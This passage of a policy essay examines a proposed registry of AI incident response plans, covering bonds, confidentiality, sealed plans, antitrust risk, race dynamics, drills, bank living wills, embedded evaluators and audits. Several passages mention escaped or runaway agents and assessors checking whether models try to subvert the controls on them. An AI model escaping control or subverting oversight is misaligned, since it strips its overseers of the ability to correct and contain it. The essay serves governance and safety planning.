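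Mengesha would give organisations greater rewards for better plans. But he also warns of "performative compliance", in which organisations file detailed plans that they lack the capacity or intention to carry out. Rewards for detail would encourage this unless organisations also lost something when they failed to carry out their plans.

Large bonds also favour rich companies. Four billion dollars is about 3 per cent of the $131 billion that Mowshowitz says Anthropic has on hand, but few start-ups could raise it. Established developers might support a bond requirement because it would keep competitors out. In Texas, about 6 per cent of producers left the market as soon as the new requirement applied to them. Most were small, and they tended to have worse environmental records than the firms that stayed, so the requirement reduced competition but also removed some of the state's worst operators.

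A start-up could pay a guarantor an annual fee instead of raising the whole sum. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the entire insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. A guarantor of a response plan would take on a much smaller risk, because it would owe a fixed amount for a broken promise, however much damage followed.

The bond should also depend on what the company would gain from a breach. A start-up that could gain $100 million by breaking its plan would need to post just over $200 million if the chance of detection were 50 per cent. If it accepted inspections that raised the chance to 95 per cent, it would need to post about $105 million. A careful company with little cash could therefore accept closer supervision instead of posting nearly half the money.

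## Who should be able to see the plans?

Nobody can punish a developer for breaking a plan without knowing its contents, so the regulator at least must see every filing. Rival developers also need to read one another's plans, because they can rely on each other's restraint only if the plans are common knowledge among them. But a detailed plan can also help hackers and competitors. A hacker who reads "two responders on every shift" learns how few people are watching overnight. A trigger tied to a research result may reveal to a rival what the company expects to achieve next year. Competition law also limits what rivals may tell each other about their future products.

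A regulator that keeps the plans to itself avoids most of these problems, but then only the regulator knows what is in them. Each developer can assume that its rivals have filed plans, but still has to guess whether any of them would pause. California already collects confidential summaries of developers' internal risks in this way.

### Four designs

The table shows who could read each part of the registry under four possible designs:

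| Design | Scenarios | Triggers | Actions | Resources | Comparative analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully public | Everyone | Everyone | Everyone | Everyone | Everyone |
| Regulator only | Regulator and filers | Regulator | Regulator | Regulator | Regulator |
| Shared among filers | Regulator and filers | Regulator and filers | Regulator and filers | Regulator and filers | Regulator and filers |
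| Tiered | Everyone | Regulator and filers | Regulator, and filers whose own plans depend on the action | Regulator | Regulator, with each filer seeing the gaps that involve it |

Mengesha suggests opening the scenario library to a broad audience while restricting the filings, and the analysis of how they fit together, to the filers and the coordinating authority. Outside researchers could then point out missing scenarios, and a company that had never heard of the registry could learn that it should file. But the public could not judge the plans themselves, so a developer with a poor plan would face little embarrassment.

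Mengesha's version would give a power company the same access as a rival developer, and each additional reader makes a leak more likely. If each of 50 filers had a 1 per cent chance of leaking the plans in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 40 per cent. The tiered design in the table reduces this risk by keeping staffing details with the regulator. Mengesha also mentions delayed release, which would restore some public scrutiny. For example, the registry could publish each plan a year after it expired, much as American regulators already publish parts of large banks' plans for their own failure.

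### What a sealed plan proves

A developer can prove that it has written a plan without showing it to anyone, by publishing the plan's cryptographic fingerprint. A standard algorithm such as SHA-256 turns any file into a string of 64 characters. The same file always produces the same string, and changing even one comma produces a completely different one. Nobody has published a practical way to make two files with the same SHA-256 fingerprint.

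Suppose a developer publishes a fingerprint of its plan on 1 March and one of its agents escapes in October. The developer then gives the plan to investigators, who compute its fingerprint. If the two fingerprints match, the plan existed by 1 March and nobody has altered it since. Anthropic withdrew earlier versions of its compliance document from its website. If it had published their fingerprints, outsiders could have checked any copies it later supplied.

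Until October, however, rivals know only that the developer has a file. They can't tell whether it promises a 90-day pause or even contains a plan. A developer could also publish the fingerprints of two contradictory plans and later reveal whichever suited it, so the registry should accept only one fingerprint per scenario. If plans are short and standardised, rivals can work out what they say before they are revealed. For example, if a form allows only 1,000 combinations of answers, a rival can compute all 1,000 fingerprints almost instantly and see which one matches. Adding a long random number to the file before computing the fingerprint prevents this.

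Sealed plans do little for coordination until somebody opens them, but they could make an exchange fairer. If every developer published a digital fingerprint of its sealed plan on Monday and showed the plan to the others on Tuesday, none could rewrite its promises after reading a rival's. The regulator could also read a sealed plan and confirm one fact about it, such as that it contains a 90-day pause. Rivals who trusted the regulator would then learn the most important part without seeing the rest.

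### Chemical plants and their worst cases

*Accidental Release Prevention Requirements; Risk Management Programs Under the Clean Air Act* (Department of Justice and Environmental Protection Agency, 2000) describes a similar choice that American regulators faced over chemical plants in the late 1990s. More than 15,000 facilities that handled large quantities of extremely hazardous chemicals had to file risk management plans with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Each plan included hypothetical accidents, with estimates of how far the chemical would travel and how many people lived within that distance. The EPA designed the filing form so it could put the plans online. It believed regulation alone would not guarantee safety, and that well-informed neighbours would press plants to reduce the danger.

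The FBI objected that anyone in the world could then search anonymously for a plant to attack. The EPA responded by posting the plans without the accident scenarios, but people could still request the scenarios in electronic form under the Freedom of Information Act. In August 1999, Congress blocked such requests for at least a year with the *Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act* (1999). Congress also told the government to weigh the risk of terrorism against the benefits of disclosure, and then write permanent rules.

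Under those rules, the public can read paper copies of the scenarios in federal reading rooms. Each person can see scenarios for up to ten facilities a month and take notes, but may not photocopy or remove anything. People can also check on a website whether a given address is within reach of a possible release, though the website doesn't give the full scenario. State and local officials can obtain the scenarios for emergency planning. As of August 2026, the rules still required at least 50 reading rooms, according to *Public access to paper copies of off-site consequence analysis information* in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations.

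It is hard to say how much safety the country gained. When the Department of Justice and EPA wrote the rules, no terrorist had caused a chemical release in the United States, though law enforcement had recently stopped two plots. The agencies acknowledged they could not estimate how many lives would be saved or lost under each option. They reasoned that a deliberate release could do far more harm than an accident, and that publishing the scenarios online would help attackers immediately, while public pressure would take time to make plants safer. This was a reasonable case for caution, but it doesn't show that the reading rooms have prevented an attack.

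The losses are easier to see. One researcher viewing ten facilities' plans a month would need 125 years to compare all 15,000. The agencies had evidence from an older programme, which published factories' toxic emissions, that easy comparison could matter. Plants named in news reports as among the worst polluters cut their emissions significantly more than other plants. Critics attributed the cuts mainly to economics and regulation, and the agencies agreed that publicity was only one cause.

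Few people now visit the reading rooms. EPA's *Distribution of Off-Site Consequence Analysis Information* records 36 visits from 2022 to 2024, or one a month for the whole country. When the agency contacted several state and local offices for an earlier review, none had recorded a visitor. The reading rooms require an appointment and photo identification, which probably discourages visits. The EPA expects a public website about chemical risks to make most of the remaining visits unnecessary.

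A registry of response plans would lose less by restricting access, because its most important readers are other filers, who need the plans to do their jobs. In the chemical case, the agencies concluded that criminals tend to avoid sources that require personal contact, so anonymous access posed the greatest danger. The registry could apply this finding by requiring readers to log in under their own names, since a log of who opened each plan would discourage misuse. If all the filers could see the log, each developer would also know which rivals had opened its plan, which would bring them closer to common knowledge.

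### The unpublished vetting framework

The chemical rules were public, although some of the filings were not. In August 2026, the White House decided not to publish the rules in its framework for vetting frontier AI models before release. President Trump had ordered the framework in June. It would define which models qualified for review, and participating companies would submit those models up to 30 days before public release. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reports that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies reviewed the draft in Washington on 4 August. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected that the country could not regulate such an important technology with "secret, voluntary rules".

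The White House finalised the framework that month but had still not released it on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. By then more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right had asked for it to be published, Gold (2026) reported in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*. Open-source developers had largely missed the preview, so Stan (2026) argued in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the secrecy favoured the big companies.

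There can be good reason to hide part of such a framework, since a developer that knew the exact test questions could train its model to pass them. But this does not justify hiding which models qualify for review or when companies should submit them. A start-up that missed the August meeting cannot prepare for rules it has never read, and outsiders cannot check whether a company followed them. Mengesha's arrangement is more sensible because it opens the scenarios to everyone and restricts only the answers.

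### When sharing a plan may be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts almost automatically condemn agreements between competitors to fix prices or limit output. They judge most other arrangements by the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to it. Exchanges of information usually fall under this rule. The legal risk is greatest when a few large competitors tell each other what they plan to do, as frontier AI developers would if they shared their plans for restraint.

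The risk varies a good deal within a plan. The following is a rough guide, since no court has considered a response plan:

| Part of the plan | Likely antitrust risk | Safer way to share it |
|---|---|---|
| Warning the owner of a system that an agent has entered | Low | Directly |
| Asking a cloud provider to cut off a runaway model | Low, but higher if the provider also develops rival models | Directly, leaving out product plans |
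| Delaying the release of a named model | High | With the regulator only |
| Pausing training if rivals do | High | Through a public agency that sets the trigger and announces whether enough developers have filed |

On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would reduce the value of their subscriptions (Fortune, 2026, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*). Their evidence is almost entirely executives' public statements and press reports (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). The plaintiffs treat Amodei's September essay on slowing down as an offer and his rivals' approving replies as acceptance. They also trace the alleged coordination to the Pacing the Frontier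 statement of July (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

Amodei had foreseen the legal problem, writing that the government need not join the companies' discussions but would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption. Stan reports that OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the next day that the company's work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind had begun weeks earlier. The plaintiffs cite the request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew the risk, and the decision to go ahead without one as proof of intent.

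The suit may well fail. American courts generally require more than parallel behaviour before they infer an agreement, and several executives can favour a slowdown without promising each other anything. But response plans would give a future plaintiff better evidence than an essay and some social media posts. A public, dated promise that depends on what rivals do helps create common knowledge, but it also looks a lot like an offer. If four of five developers filed a clause under which they would all pause on 15 March, they could hardly deny having an agreement.

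The plaintiffs do not object to companies slowing down individually, or asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption. A developer can therefore promise to stop its own hacking test within 30 minutes with little legal risk. Joint restraint carries most of the legal risk, and it is also where common knowledge matters most.

The companies' requests for protection have met with skepticism. AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more safety rules and an antitrust exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

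The US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked its panel of antitrust experts, and most of those who answered opposed a formal exemption but saw value in guidance from the agencies. One expert warns in the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) that industries have often used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. Another cites a 1978 case in which the National Society of Professional Engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected that defence, and developers who argued that competition itself makes AI unsafe could meet the same response.

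Guidance could be a business review letter, in which the Department of Justice says whether it intends to challenge a proposed arrangement, or an advisory opinion from the FTC. A registry's founders could describe which fields they wanted to share and ask for an answer before anyone filed a plan. Officials can also amend guidance more easily than Congress can amend a law, which is useful when the technology changes quickly. But a letter from one agency would not stop private plaintiffs from suing.

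The timing may be favourable, since the two agencies were already updating their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). Existing law may also allow more than the companies fear. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, by the antitrust lawyer Evan Miller, argues that several existing legal routes leave room for collective safety work.

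### A public intermediary

Developers could lower the legal risk by filing their plans with a public agency instead of sending them to each other. The agency would compare the plans, tell a cloud provider which shutdown requests to expect, and tell rival developers only whether their promises of restraint were compatible. It would keep release dates and product names confidential.

American antitrust agencies once accepted a similar arrangement for surveys of prices and wages in health care. A third party had to run the survey, the data had to be more than three months old, and each published figure had to combine data from at least five providers, with no provider accounting for more than a quarter of it. The agencies withdrew that guidance in 2023. These conditions would suit statistics on past incidents, but they would defeat the purpose of a response plan, because rivals need to know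 what each developer will do.

An agency that only forwarded messages would give developers little legal protection, since competitors can reach an illegal agreement through a go-between. The developers would have a stronger defense if the agency wrote the triggers itself and a law required them to file and carry out their plans, because they would then be obeying a regulator. Otherwise, they might appear to have struck a private bargain. The plaintiffs in the September suit stress that no agency had compelled the companies to slow down.

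### Could knowing more make the race worse?

Secrecy might improve safety even if nobody leaked or misused a plan. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a race to build a transformative AI system and found that the danger can increase when developers know more about each other's capabilities.

In their model, each developer has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a developer down, so the winner is whoever has the highest capability minus safety. The winner's AI is safe with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. Suppose there are two developers, each of which values only its own safe victory, and their capabilities are random numbers between 0 and 2. Solving the model for this case gives the following risks:

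| What each developer knows before choosing its safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| Neither capability | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 33% |
| Both capabilities | 42% |

When both capabilities are known, the outcome depends on the size of the lead. If the leader is ahead by only 0.3, its rival could catch up by abandoning all precautions, so the leader can stay ahead only by keeping its own safety level to 0.3. At that level, the chance of disaster is 70 per cent. A leader that is ahead by 1 or more can be completely safe. Developers that know neither capability cannot tell whether the race is close, and in this example cutting safety would lose them at least as much as it gained.

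The size of the effect depends on the assumptions. If capabilities range only from 0 to 1, the chance of disaster is 50 per cent when the developers know nothing about capabilities. It rises to 67 per cent when each developer knows its own capability, and learning the rival's as well adds no further danger on average.

A response plan describes what a developer intends to do, not how capable it is. Developers in the model cannot make binding promises about safety. If the two in the first example could bind themselves to full safety before learning who was ahead, there would be no disaster, and each would have a 50 per cent chance of a safe victory. That chance falls to 29 per cent if they know both capabilities and cannot bind themselves. Under the model, they therefore have good reason to exchange binding plans, preferably early.

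An unconditional promise by one developer could still backfire. Suppose developer A leads developer B by 0.5, and B learns that A will choose full safety whatever happens. B can then win by choosing a safety level just under 0.5, which leaves slightly more than a 50 per cent chance of disaster. A would lose, and the danger would be about the same as in an open race with the same lead.

Plans can also reveal capabilities indirectly. If a developer has promised to pause when its model reaches a certain score, rivals who see it pause learn that it has reached that score. A registry can limit such leaks by withholding test results and, when a trigger is met, telling only the organisations that must respond. If an agent escapes, those might be one cloud provider and one agency. A joint pause is harder to keep confidential because every participant has to know when it begins. The news could tempt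 a rival to speed up, so developers should agree on the pause, and on the penalty for breaking it, before anyone reaches the trigger.

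## How should plans be reviewed and tested?

A developer that agrees to a pause in good faith may still have no reliable way to stop its own training runs, and it would be better to discover this before an emergency. Mengesha proposes that the registry's rotating panel write the criteria for auditing plans, but does not say what they should be.

### Four questions for a reviewer

A plan can fail for several reasons, and a reviewer needs different evidence to find each of them:

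| Question | Evidence | Who could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Is the plan complete? | The filing itself, checked against the standard form | The registry's staff |
| Does it fit with other filers' plans? | Every plan for the same scenario, side by side | The public agency that holds the confidential filings |
| Can the filer carry it out? | Drills, staff rosters and tests of the tools | A paid auditor, an embedded evaluator, or engineers from another filer |
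| Did the filer act when the trigger occurred? | Logs, interviews and reports from victims | An embedded evaluator, or an agency that can demand records |

A plan can do well on one question and badly on another. For example, the hypothetical developer's plan for an escaped agent had an entry in every field, but it would have wiped machines the regulator wanted to inspect. Engineers from another company would quickly spot an unrealistic deadline, but they might judge a rival too harshly, or too leniently in the hope of similar treatment later. The rotating panel would be most useful for judging whether the promised action is a sensible response to the scenario.

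Reviewers should also judge whether a trigger occurred separately from whether harm followed. For example, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July 2026 models was low, even though the models may have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. If a plan had required action at that threshold, the low risk would not have excused Anthropic from taking it.

### How American banks plan for their own failure

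The largest banks in the United States have filed plans for their own failure, known as living wills, since 2012. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires each plan to explain how the bank could go through bankruptcy quickly and in an orderly way. The requirement originally covered banking groups with at least $50 billion in assets, but Congress raised the general threshold to $250 billion in 2018. Some smaller groups still file. The eight most important banks file every two years, alternating between a full plan and a shorter one.

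Each living will has a public section that describes the bank's business and its general strategy for bankruptcy. The details, such as how much cash each subsidiary would need, are in a confidential section that can run to thousands of pages. The Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) review the plan. They can impose sanctions only if they agree that it is not credible or would not allow an orderly bankruptcy.

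In August 2014, the agencies told eleven banks that their early plans relied on unrealistic or poorly supported assumptions about how customers, investors and regulators would behave. The FDIC's board found the plans not credible, but the Federal Reserve did not join that finding, so the banks faced no sanctions.

In April 2016, the agencies jointly rejected the plans of five of the eight largest banks: Bank of America, Bank of New York Mellon, JPMorgan Chase, State Street and Wells Fargo. The FDIC alone rejected Goldman Sachs's plan, and the Federal Reserve alone rejected Morgan Stanley's. The agencies told each of the five what was wrong and gave them until 1 October to fix it.

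Four of the five did so. Wells Fargo fixed one of its three deficiencies, but not the other two, which concerned the services its subsidiaries shared and how it had organised its legal entities. In December, the agencies barred it from setting up international banking entities or acquiring any non-bank subsidiary. They also warned that they would cap the size of its non-bank business if it did not submit an adequate plan by the end of March. The bank submitted a better plan, and the agencies lifted the restrictions in April 2017.

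The Wells Fargo case is good evidence that reviewers can get a reluctant filer to improve its plan if they can restrict something it values. The bank paid no fine, but it could not expand as it wished until it fixed its plan. A registry run by a consortium of AI developers would have no comparable power. Requiring two agencies to agree protects banks from one agency's mistakes, but it let weak plans stand for almost two years after the FDIC rejected them.

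Review also takes many rounds. In June 2024, twelve years after the first filings, the agencies still found weaknesses in how four of the eight largest banks planned to unwind their derivatives. None of the eight has had to use its plan.

### The plan that Switzerland did not use

Credit Suisse was one of about thirty banks that regulators consider most important to the world's financial system. FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, had spent years preparing with foreign counterparts for the bank's failure, and then the emergency came. Under the plan, FINMA would have wiped out the shareholders and used about CHF 73 billion of the bank's bonds to absorb losses and provide new capital. The bank could then have opened on Monday under new ownership.

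FINMA had this option ready on the weekend of 18–19 March 2023, when customers had withdrawn so much money that the bank could not keep operating. Instead, the authorities announced on Sunday that UBS, the bank's main Swiss rival, would buy it for CHF 3 billion. The government agreed to cover up to CHF 9 billion of UBS's losses. The finance minister, Karin Keller-Sutter, argued that following the plan would probably have caused an international financial crisis.

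The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, concluded in October 2023 that the authorities could have carried out the plan, but it also found obstacles. American securities law complicated the use of bonds held by investors in the United States, and Switzerland had no standing law that let the government guarantee central bank loans to a failing bank. That power, which a response plan would list under "With", was missing when the trigger occurred, and the government had to create it by emergency decree.

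The authorities never used the plan, so no one knows whether it would have worked. It probably still helped, because it gave them a fallback if UBS refused to take over Credit Suisse. But a plan that officials may set aside is a weak guide for others preparing for the same event. The takeover wiped out about CHF 16 billion of Credit Suisse's riskiest bonds while its shareholders received CHF 3 billion, although many investors had expected shareholders to lose everything first. A Swiss court ruled in October 2025 that the write-off was unlawful, and FINMA said it would appeal.

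A government facing a runaway AI model might also prefer an option that nobody had filed. For example, it could order a cloud provider to keep the model running so that investigators could watch it, when every other filer had prepared for a shutdown. Reviewers should therefore ask public agencies to include in their plans the main alternatives they would consider and whom they would tell if they changed course. Reviewers should also check whether any step depends on money or legal powers that the filer does not have yet.

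### What drills can measure

A tabletop exercise shows whether people know the plan and whether different organisations' plans conflict, but not whether the tools work. To check the tools, a filer needs a functional drill, in which staff actually stop a test or cut off an account. In July 2026, OpenAI overlooked a running model during a shutdown, a risk that such a drill could have revealed beforehand.

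American nuclear plants have one of the most developed systems of scored exercises. Every two years, each plant holds a full exercise with state and local governments. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) inspects the operator's performance, and the Federal Emergency Management Agency evaluates the authorities outside the plant. Operators have 15 minutes to classify an emergency once signs of it are available, and another 15 to notify state and local governments.

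The NRC's drill score is the share of classifications, notifications and recommendations for protecting the public that staff got right and on time over the previous two years. A score below 90 per cent brings closer oversight, and one below 70 per cent brings even closer oversight. A separate score is the share of key emergency staff who have recently taken part in a drill or a real event, with a threshold of 80 per cent. This prevents an operator from sending its best team to every exercise.

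Pooling results over two years makes sense because a single drill is weak evidence. Suppose one developer would meet its 30-minute deadline in 95 per cent of drills, and another in only 70 per cent. The weaker developer would still probably pass a single drill. If each runs ten drills and must pass at least nine, the better developer has a 91 per cent chance of succeeding and the weaker one 15 per cent. Requiring ten out of ten would fail almost all developers like the weaker one, but also 40 per cent of those like the better one.

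The nuclear scores have hardly been tested against real accidents, because no American plant has had one as serious as Three Mile Island since 1979. A high score shows that staff perform well in exercises they have trained for, but it is harder to say how they would cope with an accident nobody had imagined.

### Whether preparedness scores predict performance

COVID-19 was a much larger test of preparedness scores. In 2019, the Global Health Security Index rated 195 countries from 0 to 100 on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. The United States came first with 83.5 and the United Kingdom second with 77.9. Both then suffered some of the heaviest early losses among rich countries.

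Researchers disagree about how badly the index failed. *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (2022), a *Lancet* study of 177 countries, found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and infection or fatality rates up to September 2021. Countries whose people trusted the government and one another had fewer infections. In *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19 excess mortality*, Jorge Ledesma and colleagues (2023) found that higher scores went with lower excess mortality once they adjusted for age and for deaths that countries had not reported. Some of these researchers had helped to create the index, which is a reason for caution but does not make the adjustments wrong. Even if their finding is right, the United States did much worse than its score would suggest.

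The index mostly measured what countries had, such as laboratories, laws and written plans. It could not measure whether leaders would use them promptly or whether the public would cooperate. A registry that scored response plans mainly on their text would have the same weakness, so drill results and conduct in real incidents should count for more than the text.

Drills help only if somebody fixes the problems they reveal. In 2016, the British government ran Exercise Cygnus, which simulated an influenza pandemic and showed that the country could not cope with a severe one. By June 2020, officials had completed only 8 of the exercise's 22 recommendations, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry. A registry should give each problem an owner and a deadline, and repeat that part of the drill after the deadline.

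### Evaluators inside the company

An evaluator embedded in a company could watch a real response from the inside, which even frequent audits do not allow. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures, including how staff respond to worrying behaviour, as on the model.

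When Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators in September 2026, he wanted them to report incidents, verify that a company kept to its safety practices and commitments, and help assess how it trained its models. Anthropic announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access, and that it was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture (*An update on independent evaluators* (2026)). Six METR employees have workspace and equipment at Anthropic, and access similar to that of the company's own risk assessment teams (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026)).

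The terms of outside review have also improved. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under an older agreement that let Anthropic veto publication or redact anything, though Anthropic did neither. Anthropic says it cannot veto findings under the new arrangement. It can still require redactions within agreed categories, and it decides what belongs in them. In its October assessment, METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them, so readers at least knew that important evidence was missing.

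OpenAI followed on 16 November with four assessors, as OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* explains:

| Assessor | What it will examine at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert the controls on them, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers |
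| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and probably its monitoring systems later |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception |

These are useful subjects, but none of the four is mainly tasked with checking how OpenAI's staff respond to an incident. The assignments are also short, so an emergency might well occur after the teams have left. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot.

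Critics say the programme falls short of the employee-like access that Altman promised in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for this work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

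Restrictions on publishing what evaluators hear in conversations matter a great deal for reviewing response plans. An engineer might tell an evaluator that the duty officer ignored an alert and that nobody wrote it down. Under terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it independently. Apollo could, however, say that OpenAI had declined to confirm something and explain how that limited its conclusions. Mowshowitz welcomes the voluntary programme but agrees that it does not meet Altman's pledge.

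### Who can dismiss the evaluator?

Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it is too small and too close to Anthropic, and any authority it has there lasts only as long as Anthropic allows. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies.

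METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, though companies have given it access and free use of their models, according to its *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*. METR (2026) also publicly criticised part of Anthropic's February risk report for not adequately supporting its conclusion, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

But an evaluator that needs a company's cooperation may soften its work without being asked. METR acknowledges this in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot, and each could withdraw silently before approving the use of its information. METR set a fairly high bar for disputing redactions and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main assessment, though it stands by its conclusions.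 Allowing silent withdrawal would be a serious flaw in a response plan, because a developer could dismiss its evaluator just before breaking a promise. Contracts should require both sides to announce the end of an arrangement immediately and give their reasons.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that it matters who chooses and pays the assessor. Factories there had hired their own pollution auditors, who routinely reported emissions just under the legal limit. In the experiment, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), auditors were assigned to factories at random, paid from a central fund and subject to random checks. They became 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories cut their pollution. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it cannot show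 how much random assignment achieved alone. A registry could still adopt all these measures by charging filers a levy and assigning evaluators from an approved list, though the list would be short because few organisations have the necessary expertise.

Legal authority does not guarantee enforcement either. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, about three times the average for similar banks. The Federal Reserve concluded in its own review that supervisors had not acted forcefully enough. An evaluator who finds that a developer has missed its deadline therefore needs to report to someone who will act on the finding.

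Anthropic aims to produce a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support the funding, access and independence of embedded evaluators. Amodei also wants a federal law on frontier AI to cover embedded evaluators and auditing. Congress could write such a law to end the company's power to dismiss the evaluators.

### How much checking is enough?

In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Miles Brundage and colleagues propose grading audits by how much assurance they give. They define frontier AI auditing as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, based on deep access to non-public information. Their four AI Assurance Levels range from AAL-1, an audit of particular systems over a limited period, to AAL-4, continuous verification designed to withstand deliberate deception. They recommend AAL-1 as the starting point for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term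 goal for the most advanced developers.

Response plans do not all need the same level of assurance. A developer has little reason to break a promise to ask a cloud provider to shut down a runaway model, so a modest audit should be enough. A promise to pause training alongside rivals needs something close to AAL-4, which auditors do not yet know how to provide in full. The promises that matter most for restraint will therefore probably remain the hardest to verify for some time.

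Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of auditing is premature, because companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that an outsider could cleanly verify, and the science of measuring loss-of-control risk is still young. This is a strong objection to certifying that a model is safe, but a weaker one to checking a response plan, since an auditor can time how long a developer takes to stop a test without knowing how dangerous the model is.

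Auditors also need something besides the developer's own document to check it against. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, makes this point about OpenAI's proposed federal law, under which auditors would check whether a company followed its own framework. Such an audit would miss anything the company had left out of its framework or redacted from its reports. Khan calls for fixed contents, a regular schedule, a place to file, someone to settle disputes over redactions, and a regulator that holds the unredacted version. A registry with standard scenarios and fields would provide most of these.

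### How the registry itself could fail

Mengesha names four ways in which a registry could fail, and recommends regular review of its design instead of a fixed structure. Mengesha does not say how a reviewer would recognise each failure, so the signs below are suggestions. The remedies combine Mengesha's design with lessons from the older regimes:

| Failure | Sign that a reviewer could look for | Remedy |
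|---|---|---|
| Hollow filings | The people named in a plan have never read it, or cannot carry it out in an unannounced drill | Penalties for inaction, and closer audits of filers that do badly |
| False confidence | Filers expect to do much better in drills than they do, and seldom revise their plans afterwards | Drills that depart from the script, with deadlines for fixing problems |
| Badly chosen scenarios | Real incidents match no scenario, or filers give the same answer to dozens of them | Updates after every serious incident, and suggestions from outsiders |
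| Capture | The panel drops or narrows scenarios after a filer objects, without giving a technical reason | Rotating membership, declared interests and published reasons |

The registry can easily measure false confidence by asking each filer for a forecast before a drill. A developer that expects to stop a test in 20 minutes and takes 90 learns how much it overestimated its speed, which a pass or fail result would not show. False confidence is also the failure that a registry could most easily make worse, because a high score may persuade executives that they have finished preparing.

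Reviewers can check the choice of scenarios by comparing the library with the past year's incidents. If only 4 of 20 serious incidents resembled any scenario, the library is probably too narrow. The panel could then group incidents that call for the same response, whatever caused them. Adding a separate scenario for each of the other 16 would be a mistake because filers would have less time to prepare for each one.

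Capture is the hardest failure to detect, because a panel may narrow a scenario for good reasons even when the change also suits a company. Mengesha points out that officials can cause it too, if they add scenarios to expand their own powers. Rotating the panel's members can only help so much, because many qualified people have worked for a frontier developer or may want to later, and frequent rotation would quickly use up the rest. Barring members from joining a filer for a year or two after they leave the panel would help, but some good candidates would then refuse to serve.
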